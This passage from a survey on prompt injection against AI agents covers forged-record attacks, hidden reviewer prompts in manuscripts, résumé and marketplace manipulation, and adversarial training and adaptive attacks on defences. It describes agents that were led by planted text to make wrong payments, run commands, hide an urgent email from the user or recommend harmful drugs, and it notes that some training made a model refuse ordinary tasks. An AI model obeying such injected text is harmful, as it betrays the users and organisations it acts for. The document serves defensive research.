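Two other parts of AuthorityFlow mainly helped the agent complete its work. When AuthorityFlow gave each source one fixed level of trust, whatever the task, benign utility fell from 82.64% to 59.72% and attack success barely changed. When it used only direct evidence and ignored the intermediate facts, benign utility fell to 56.94%. Fixed trust blocks legitimate uses of a document along with harmful ones, which may partly explain why CaMeL fails so many ordinary tasks.

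Unlike CaMeL, AuthorityFlow cannot offer a guarantee, because a language model does the checking. The default checker is another copy of Qwen3.6-27B. With GPT-4o as the checker, attack success rose to 15.28%, and with Llama-3.3-70B it rose to 24.31% while benign utility fell to 62.50%. Wang and colleagues list the checker's resistance to complex adversarial reasoning as future work. They also built the benchmark around the same idea of authority that AuthorityFlow uses, and ran the competing defences in their official or default versions, so an independent test could well be less favourable to AuthorityFlow.

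### Forged records

AuthorityFlow must identify which parts of a tool result an outsider wrote. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues published tests of agent data injection, in which an agent mistakes an attacker's text for a trusted record, such as the sender of an email or the result of an earlier tool call.

They added 108 such attacks to *AgentDojo* and ran them against GPT-5.2. For comparison, they ran the 935 existing attacks that try to give the agent new instructions. Those succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of cases under every defence, while forged records worked far more often:

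| Defence | Success rate of forged records |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Model that checks actions against the request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed in advance | 40.7% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict policies | 0.0% |

The incoming filter, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged about a third of the instruction attacks but none of the 108 forgeries, which contained no suspicious orders. The model that checks actions allowed 94 of the forgeries and sent the other 14 to a person. It correctly identified the forged data as the cause in only one of those 14, so its explanations would have misled the reviewer in the other 13.

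Isolation helped, but the version of CaMeL without policies still failed in a quarter of the cases. Its planner never received the forged records, but the quarantined model did and returned the attacker's values to the plan. With normal policies, CaMeL should have blocked more of these values, but Choi and colleagues found that its software dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value, and reported this as a bug. Differences in attacks, settings or code may explain why CaMeL's policies worked so much better for Wang and colleagues.

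The strict version also tracks indirect influence, such as an untrusted value that determines which branch of a program runs. It stopped every forgery, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. With Progent or the random codes, the agent completed more than 80% of ordinary tasks, but more than a fifth of the attacks got through.

Some of these successes were false answers rather than redirected actions. In one type of attack, a false entry in a list of transactions led the agent to give the user a wrong total. Only nine of the 108 attacks were in the banking environment, so the overall success rate may not be a good estimate for payments.

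Choi and colleagues also tested six models outside an agent, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked the models questions about records that contained forged entries. On structured records such as emails and calendar entries, the models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases. On web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

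### The affected products

The attacks also worked on the commercial agents Claude in Chrome and Google's Antigravity, and on the open-source Nanobrowser. In each, text on a web page led the agent to click a button of the attacker's choice. In a demonstration on a test shop, the user asked Claude in Chrome to summarise customer reviews, and the agent clicked the button to buy the product.

In one attack, the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each ran a stranger's command because they treated it as a recommendation from a maintainer of the software project. In another, each accepted a malicious change to a project's code after reviewing a harmless change that did not exist. When connected to email, ChatGPT and Claude also named the wrong person as a message's sender.

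Several of these products asked the user for approval, but their requests did not reveal the problem. Claude in Chrome named the website but not the button it was about to click. Claude Code repeated the false claim that the command came from a maintainer, and a programmer who believed it would have had little reason to refuse.

The attack on web pages failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gives buttons random identifiers that an outsider cannot easily predict. In the tests on models, random identifiers reduced the attack's success rate on web pages to zero unless the attacker guessed the right one. They offer less protection when the agent processes a whole list, because a forged entry can change a total without imitating any particular identifier.

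Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to all the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. An acknowledgement does not mean that a vendor has fixed a flaw. The demonstrations show that each attack could work in the version tested, but they do not measure how often it would succeed in ordinary use.

### Instructions, data and authority

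Instruction attacks rarely worked on GPT-5.2, so training a model to treat tool results as data is clearly worthwhile. But the same model accepted forged records in about half of the tests, so separating instructions from data is not enough. The owner also has to decide which data may determine which part of an action.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that even an isolated planner would remain vulnerable if planted text changed only the result of a tool call. For example, a hotel's listing could make the model recommend that hotel every time.

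Whether a document may supply a value has to be determined from something other than the document. If the clerk asks the agent to pay each supplier through the account in the register, AuthorityFlow can reject an account number from an invoice. If the clerk asks it to pay the account printed on each invoice, the invoice is a permitted source, and a false account number can pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that highly ambiguous requests and incomplete tool descriptions make the permissions uncertain.

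*AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks for a particular agent and defence. Its attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request let content that an attacker could reach determine arguments or actions, even with strong content filters. Defences worked best when the request specified exactly what the agent should do. These results suggest that a firm could get some protection by stating in its standing instructions that account numbers must come from the register, although the model might not always follow them.

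Deciding which source may provide a value does not ensure that the value is correct. For example, a dishonest supplier can still inflate the amount on an invoice.

### From simulated tools to real payments

The placeholders in *AgentDojo* put the attacker's text where the agent is likely to read it. A real attacker first has to get a document into the right folder, perhaps past a spam filter or a person who knows the supplier. The success rates therefore estimate how often an attack works once its text has reached the agent, and the share of all invoices that lead to theft would be far lower.

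Simulated tools also leave out what happens after the tool call. A bank might question a payment to a new account, or a supplier might phone about a payment that never arrived. These checks could reduce the loss without changing the attack success rate.

A model's performance also depends on the benchmark. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks, most of which use restricted, simulated environments, and ran twelve models on four of them. The four benchmarks' rankings of the models had a Kendall's *W* of only 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, but a good score on one is weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

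None of the detailed results for altered arguments come from the leading models of late 2026. Qwen3.6-27B is fairly small, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models resist planted instructions much better, but that progress may not extend to altered arguments. Without a defence, Qwen3.6-27B used the attacker's value in 93.06% of cases, compared with 57.64% for the much older GPT-4o.

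## Experiments on swaying an agent's choice or verdict

If an agent is authorised to either pay or hold invoices, an attacker who wants a doubtful one paid only has to sway the agent's judgement. Researchers have tested this kind of influence on models that buy products, shortlist job applicants, review scientific papers, grade essays and give medical advice.

Such decisions often have no agreed right answer, so researchers give a model the same task with and without the attacker's text. If *t* is the option the attacker wants, the effect of the text is

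*E* = P(*t* chosen | text present) − P(*t* chosen | text absent)

When the model gives a score, the effect is the difference between the average scores with and without the injection. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) includes a small test on 100 school essays. A command inserted into the essays raised GPT-4.1's marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. The grading prompt had no protection against injection.

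A clean run, without the attacker's text, shows what the model would otherwise have decided, but that decision may also be wrong. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs, adding or removing qualifications so that they knew which version should be stronger. Human experts agreed with the intended order in only 79.6% of 186 judgements. A study that records only yes or no can also miss an influence that a score would reveal. When the résumé lacked three required qualifications, the model Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the candidate a lower score for all 14 jobs, but shortlisted the candidate less often for only two.

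### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found instructions for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) from 14 universities in eight countries. The Japan Times reported that the authors had used white text or extremely small type to hide the instructions from human readers.

Finding such an instruction does not show that it worked. In a test described in *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o wrote positive reviews of papers with one of these instructions added, but it had already rated the papers highly without the instruction. It also ignored a request to leave out negative points. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) describes another informal test, in which hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

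Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, ran a larger test on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed the papers with no added text, with text asking for high scores, and with text asking for low scores. These are the shares of papers that four of the models rated as acceptable:

| Model | No added text | Asking for high scores | Asking for low scores |
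|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Human reviewers had given acceptable ratings 43% of the time. The request for high scores seems to have had little effect on Gemini, but only because it already accepted almost everything. The request for low scores shows that the added text could completely control Gemini's verdict. Llama appears resistant, but 56% of its ratings were values the review form did not allow, so it may just have been bad at following instructions.

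Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers, with and without a hidden instruction. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash gave at least 8 out of 10 to between 63% and 69% of the papers it had rated below 8 without it, depending on the conference. For GPT-5.4, the share was between 0.3% and 4.9%. Some of GPT-5.4's increases may be ordinary variation, because papers picked for their low scores tend to do a little better on a second review. About a third of its reviews also contained fewer criticisms with the instruction, but there was no second review without the instruction to show how much of that it caused.

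### How conferences responded

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, declared in July 2025 that hiding an instruction in a paper to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct. It had forbidden reviewers to write reviews with language models, but its *Publication Ethics* compares hiding such an instruction to bribing a reviewer who is not supposed to take bribes. The organisers found a handful of cases among accepted papers. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee but did not withdraw the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

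Other conferences adopted similar rules. ICLR classed hidden instructions as research misconduct for 2026, and the computer-vision conference CVPR made them an ethics violation that can lead to rejection without review. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected for containing hidden instructions, although the conference's policy had not explicitly banned them.

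In 2026 ICML's organisers hid instructions in every submission to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The instructions told any model reading the file to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. The organisers checked every flagged review by hand and calculated a probability of 0.0001 that the method had wrongly flagged even one.

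These cases show that text hidden in a document can reach a language model even when the rules allow only people to read it. In the organisers' tests shortly before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, far above the success rate against GPT-5.4 in the tests by Li, Xiong and colleagues. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, but a request to include a harmless phrase is also less suspicious than a demand for praise. A model that ignores demands for praise may still follow hidden instructions that look innocent.

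NeurIPS, a third machine-learning conference, also planted hidden instructions in papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the reviewer Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the text. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper.

### Orders and flattery in hiring

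The hidden instructions in manuscripts were commands, but job applicants can also try to influence a model with praise. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. A model ranked ten applicants for an IT support job, and one résumé contained either a sentence praising the applicant or a command to rank the applicant above everyone else. Neither added any qualifications. In the first experiment, all ten applicants had five years of experience.

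| Model | Places gained with praise | Places gained with a command | Runs in which praise helped | Runs in which a command helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.4% | 59.7% |

Praise worked as well as a command on DeepSeek, but on GPT-4o-mini praise rarely worked, while the command often did. A test that used only commands would have made the two models look more alike than they are.

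In a second experiment, five applicants had ten years of experience and five had five years. With DeepSeek, a command moved a less experienced applicant up by an average of 6.5 places. If the model would otherwise have ranked the less experienced five in places six to ten, such an applicant would finish between first and second on average. Praise moved such an applicant up by three places and helped in only 41% of runs.

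The gains shrank as more applicants used the same trick and almost disappeared once about 80% did, because not everyone can move up a ranking. Competition would not protect the firm with the forty invoices, because the agent decides separately whether to pay each one, so ten suppliers who sway it could all get paid.

### Competing sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which AI agents buy meals or building services for customers. The agents search a list of businesses, message the businesses' agents, receive offers and make payments. To test manipulation, the researchers had a business use one of five tactics in its description: false credentials, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors, a mild injected command or a strong one. An honest description served as the control.

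Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also largely resisted them, although the strong command had some effect on Gemini. Commands often diverted every payment to the manipulative business when the buyer was GPT-4o or one of two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. False credentials and invented popularity also increased payments to that business from the two small models.

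A seller could also exploit the buyers without any manipulative text, by answering quickly. The buyers accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. Even Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. Researchers who don't control the order of offers might therefore attribute a sale to persuasion when the seller won by answering first.

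*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) shuffles the positions of eight products over 200 trials. A second model then rewrites one product's description to make it more appealing, without inventing features, and the researchers run another 200 trials. Because the product and its price stay the same, any change in its share of purchases beyond random variation comes from the wording.

Measuring influence in money is another way to avoid deciding which product is best. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) pairs products, gives one a sales cue and varies the price until the agent chooses both equally often. For example, if an agent chooses a €25 product with a badge as often as an otherwise identical €20 one without it, the badge is worth €5 to the seller. This measures the customer's possible loss more directly than a success rate does.

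### Commands, persuasion and the line between them

Commands and persuasion call for different remedies. A model that obeys a command in a résumé has treated the applicant's text as if it came from the owner, whereas a model that gives too much weight to an applicant's boast may still have correctly attributed it to the applicant. If a study combines both in a single success rate, developers could lower that rate by training the model to ignore commands while leaving it just as easy to persuade.

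In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised AI review scores without inserting any commands. They used software to reword only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers. The abstract made up about 3.5% of each paper. A model reviewed each version eight times, and the researchers counted a success only if the average score rose by a statistically significant amount.

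At least one of three rewording strategies succeeded for about 38% of papers. Successful rewording added an average of 1.31 points out of ten with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 mini. With three attempts per paper at the usual 5% significance level, about 14% of papers could show a success by chance, so the true share is probably lower than 38%, though still substantial. The models also gave higher marks for scientific soundness, even though the experiments had not changed.

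One strategy exaggerated the paper's contribution, while another reworded the abstract without changing its meaning. The second is hard to tell apart from ordinary editing, and a conference could hardly forbid authors to improve their abstracts. Exaggeration can also arise without anyone planning an attack. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a market for software tools in which AI sellers distorted their product descriptions after being instructed only to get selected more often.

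Knowing that text is hidden is not enough to classify it as prompt injection. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), a study of résumés from working hiring systems, separates hidden instructions from hidden data, such as lists of skills or invented experience. A hidden list of skills contains no command and may be true, but the applicant has still given the model text that a recruiter cannot see.

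Some attacks combine a command with a false claim. The strong command in *Magentic Marketplace* told buyers to avoid the competitors and falsely claimed that the authorities had closed or were investigating them. If a buyer then avoided the competitors, the result does not show whether it obeyed the command or believed the claim.

The same problem affects the medical experiment by Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They simulated conversations between patients and three inexpensive models, and in half of the conversations they added text to the patient's messages. Some of this text fitted the patient's situation and promoted a particular treatment, while some cited invented studies or guidelines. The models recommended an unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 conversations with the added text and 4 of 108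 without it, a difference of about 91 percentage points.

In these medical tests, doctors can judge which answer is wrong. In the most extreme case, the injected text promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. In a small follow-up test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended it in five of five attacked conversations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. None recommended it in the conversations without an attack. The attacker could alter the patient's own messages, which gives more control than writing a document for the agent to read, so the rates are not evidence of how often a false web page or medical leaflet would succeed.

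### Why checks and isolation miss a swayed choice

An action check would allow almost any of these choices, just as it would allow the agent either to pay or to hold a doubtful invoice. A rule could block a recommendation of thalidomide during pregnancy, but it cannot determine which of two acceptable restaurants the agent should recommend.

Isolation cannot prevent the influence either, because some model has to read the résumé to assess the applicant, and a favourable verdict from that model is all the applicant needs.

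Marking the untrusted text can still help against commands. Roy and colleagues report that models followed instructions embedded in résumés about 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% of the time when the prompt separated the résumé from the owner's instructions. The improvement varied between models. A warning and spotlighting sharply reduced the problem in two models, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the instructions. It is not obvious how marking could stop flattery or false claims, because the model is supposed to consider what the applicant says.

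Baxi and colleagues gave the model all ten résumés together, so text in one applicant's résumé could influence how it judged the others. If a separate model scored each résumé in isolation, an applicant could still inflate their own score but could not disparage anyone else.

### Making a verdict harder to sway

An owner can first make sure the model reads only what a person would see. Keuper found that PDF text extractors passed on white or tiny text, while a tool that read images of the pages did not. This safeguard removes hidden instructions but leaves visible praise and false claims in place.

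Structured fields can reduce the room for persuasion. An application form might ask for years of experience and professional certificates, but not for applicants' opinions of their own ability. Baxi and colleagues recommend relying less on free-form self-promotion, although they did not test a system without it. The model's answer could also be structured, with each required qualification marked as met or not met and the evidence cited, so that ordinary software can decide whom to shortlist.

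Errors in a model's justification make some swayed verdicts easier to find. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 attempts to reverse a model's decision, made through a résumé or by an unauthorised user. The attempt succeeded in 93 cases, and in all of them the model's justification had a new problem. Such problems appeared in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. Sometimes the model marked a missing qualification as met, which a recruiter could discover by checking the résumé. In other cases, the decision contradicted the model's own reasons, which software could detect. Roy and colleagues did not test whether recruiters would find these errors.

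A structured field can still contain a false claim, so the owner needs sources that the applicant or seller does not control. The agent could check a certificate with the organisation that issued it, or a restaurant's hygiene rating with the health authority. There is little evidence for this approach. *Magentic Marketplace* calls systems for establishing trust essential when agents are vulnerable to manipulation, but does not test one. Independent records also cannot settle matters of taste or determine how much weight a model should give a true but irrelevant award.

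Asking the same model again is less useful than it sounds. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that two of their three rewording strategies made repeated scores more consistent as well as higher, so an editor might trust the inflated score more. Removing parts of the document is a better test. If *s*(*x*) is the average score for document *x* and *x*₋ᵢ is the document without part *i*, the influence of that part is

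Δᵢ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*₋ᵢ)

A large Δ for a part with no evidence, such as a sentence of praise, would be a reason to distrust the score. For a paper, the editor could have the model judge the methods and results without the abstract. The experiments on résumés and abstracts suggest that this check could work, because they altered only a small part of each document and measured how the verdict changed, but none tested it as a defence. The check would also require extra runs for every part and could miss a false claim that the author repeats throughout the document.

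Human review can concentrate on decisions that are close or expensive. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near the cut-off, where a small push can change the result. But in the peer-review experiment, rewording succeeded for more than half of the papers the model had clearly rejected and less than 30% of the borderline ones. Some ratings rose from 3, a rejection, to 6, just above the line for acceptance, so reviewing papers on both sides of the line would catch some of these. Reviewing only decisions near the cut-off would miss the less experienced applicants whom a command moved close to the top of DeepSeek's ranking.

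For high-stakes decisions, a person should review the case even when the model is confident, preferably before seeing its recommendation. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI recommendations changed the decisions of people screening résumés. In an accounts department, a clerk could decide whether to pay a large, doubtful invoice before looking at the agent's answer.

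## How trained resistance holds up against attackers who adapt

Splitting an agent in two or checking its actions doesn't change the language model itself. Developers also train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, which is probably the main reason the standard attacks of 2024 rarely work on current models. But training gives no guarantee. A model can resist every attack in a published collection and still be redirected by an attacker who knows its defences and keeps trying.

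### Teaching a model whose instructions count

OpenAI researchers described the basic idea in 2024 and called it the instruction hierarchy. As Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain in *GPT-Red* (2026), the hierarchy ranks the parts of the input by privilege, with the system prompt first, then the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and tool results. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the more privileged one. An invoice reaches the agent as a tool result, so no order in it should override the clerk's request.

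One way to teach this is by example. Developers record what the model does on a task with clean documents, plant an instruction in one of the documents, and train the model to act as it did before. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

−Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is the action at step *t* of the clean run, *H*′ₜ is the history with the planted text in it, and π is the probability that the model gives to the action. A defence called StruQ works this way.

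SecAlign also shows the model what to avoid. Its developers pair two responses to the same contaminated input *x*: a desired response *y*⁺, which answers the user, and an undesired response *y*⁻, which obeys the planted text. If an invoice contains a planted order, *y*⁺ might report the amount due and *y*⁻ might carry out the order. In simplified form, training increases

log π(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *x*)

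so that the model becomes more likely to answer the user than to obey the invoice. *SecPO* (2026), which builds on this method, uses 19,157 such pairs and gives untrusted data an input role of its own.

With reinforcement learning, the model attempts whole tasks and learns from the outcome. He, Wang and colleagues write the reward for a run under attack as

*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*)

where *U* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The agent earns the reward only by paying the suppliers and ignoring the planted text. It gets nothing for abandoning the invoices and nothing for paying the thief, so it cannot learn from the reward alone which mistake it made.

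Instructing a model to watch for injections protects it much less than training it to resist them. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with an instruction to look for injections before acting. The overall attack success rate fell only from 16.97% to 14.75%, and on banking tasks it rose from 31.25% to 36.81%. With the same instruction, a version of the model trained to resist injection had a rate of 1.05% overall and 4.86% on banking tasks.

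### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested whether published defences could withstand an attacker who adapts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the twelve mainly protect against users who want harmful answers, and adaptive attacks beat those at least 96% of the time. The other ten protect against prompt injection:

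| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on preference pairs | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections with a separate model | Above 90% for each |
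| PIGuard | Detects injections with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Several of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks. The standard *AgentDojo* attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

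Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together found a successful attack in every case, while an automated attacker did so in 69% of cases. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 69 against MELON.

The table does not rank the defences, because each faced a test close to the one its developers had used. StruQ's test, for example, was whether an attacker could make the model output a chosen phrase, which is very different from redirecting a payment. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and those who faced detectors could see the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, and did not measure the resources a fraudster would need. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection,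 since detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

In all ten defences, the acting model reads the attacker's text, at least when no detector flags it. The results therefore do not undermine the guarantee of a design such as CaMeL, whose planner never receives that text.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of StruQ and Meta SecAlign with earlier work on image recognition. Training an image classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures protected it against those pictures and little else. Meaningful robustness came only from training that generated new attacks against the model as it learned.

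### Training against an attacker that learns

Several developers now train models in this way. *SecPO* searches for the injection that works best against the model's current state, using 240 trials per search, and trains on the result. The search takes a lot of computing, so *SecPO* runs it on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and reuses the injections to train larger models such as Qwen3.6-27B. For the larger models, however, the injections are again a fixed collection.

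OpenAI trains the attacker as well as the defenders. Its language model GPT-Red learned to find prompt injections by attacking a varied group of models while those models learned to resist. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting and finishing their tasks. OpenAI used roughly as much computing power for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of methods, so the researchers added defenders with different weaknesses.

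OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of a difficult class of direct injections, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1, which had learned the instruction hierarchy but had not been trained against GPT-Red. For indirect injection, Wallace and colleagues reserved the stronger half of a set of attacks, and some entire types of task, for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red generated new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded, even without the other protections in OpenAI's products. However, GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and a different attacker might do better.

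GPT-Red also attacked a working agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs built the agent, which talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In the attack on the real agent, GPT-Red falsely indicated that a message came from a trusted administrator. Pricing and ordering are part of this agent's job, so these are redirected decisions much like the fortieth payment, although here the attacker could write to the agent directly.

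### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues reported a case in which training on more attacks did not help more than training on fewer. They used two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack two small models on 560 practice tasks, and then trained each model on the attacks that had worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. On Llama-8B, PISmith collected only slightly more attacks than RL-Hammer, 1,783 to 1,671.

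They tested the trained models on 40 *AgentDojo* cases with three kinds of attack that the models had not seen. These are the success rates of whichever attack worked best:

| Model and training | After PISmith's attacks | After RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-8B, learning from examples | 20.0% | 15.0% |
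| Qwen3-4B, learning from examples | 12.5% | 15.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, but the evidence is weak. The biggest difference is 19 cases against 11, which could arise by chance about one time in ten if the two results were independent samples. The other differences are one or two cases.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the weakest trained version of that model resisted more than half of them, so the finding also does not mean that training made the models worse than no training.

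He, Wang and colleagues think the larger collection contained many attacks that used the same few methods. Both tools are designed to keep their attacks varied, but they measure differences in wording, which an attacker can change without changing the method. To test this, the researchers sorted the attacks by method and measured how well each collection covered the methods in a separate set of attacks. For both tools, coverage stopped improving early on.

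The PIPETTE training system rewards the attacker for successful attacks that use a new method. Fixed attacks almost never worked on the models it trained, and attackers who kept revising their text succeeded 0% to 10% of the time. No independent test has confirmed these results yet, but the explanation is consistent with OpenAI's experience with attackers trained against a single defender.

Training can also make an agent less useful. Learning from examples cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40.21% to about 16%, whichever collection of examples the researchers used. The model probably learned to stop whenever a document contained something that sounded like an order. An agent with this habit might fail to pay a firm's suppliers, because an invoice is a request for payment. PIPETTE avoided the loss on Qwen3-4B, which completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before training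 and 64.95% after.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest public test of trained models is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that CAISI helped to analyse. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 main scenarios and against Opus in 13.

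Meta's SecAlign model, one of the 13, was trained specifically to resist injection, but it belonged to a group of open-weight models that were generally less robust than the leading commercial ones.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One message in the inbox looks like marketing and contains the attacker's text. The agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary. The user could then miss the deadline and lose money. Marking emails as read is an ordinary part of sorting an inbox, so the action itself doesn't look suspicious.

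An attack in the Arena usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply for concealment. Sometimes the reply also had to mislead the user about what the agent had done. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment criterion because users tend to read only the final reply. Most products also show a log of the agent's actions, but the logs are often too long and complex for users to check. If the assistant had mentioned that it had marked the contract email as read, the user could have opened the email in time.

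The criterion lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second test in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. For a firm that pays suppliers by instant transfer, the harmful-action rates may be more relevant, because even if the agent openly reports a wrong payment, the report could arrive too late to stop it.

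Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks within a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack, including the tools the agent had used, and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A fraudster who sends an invoice to a firm would normally know none of this.

The figures are an upper bound only with respect to what the attacker knows. The rates average over skilled and unskilled participants, so an expert could succeed more often. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, and the one model tested both ways was more resistant with it.

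The researchers later reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will overestimate how well it resists.

### What developers report at release

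For the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic used a successor to the Arena with 28 new scenarios. The testers selected 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.1%. These are the chances of at least one success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
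| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

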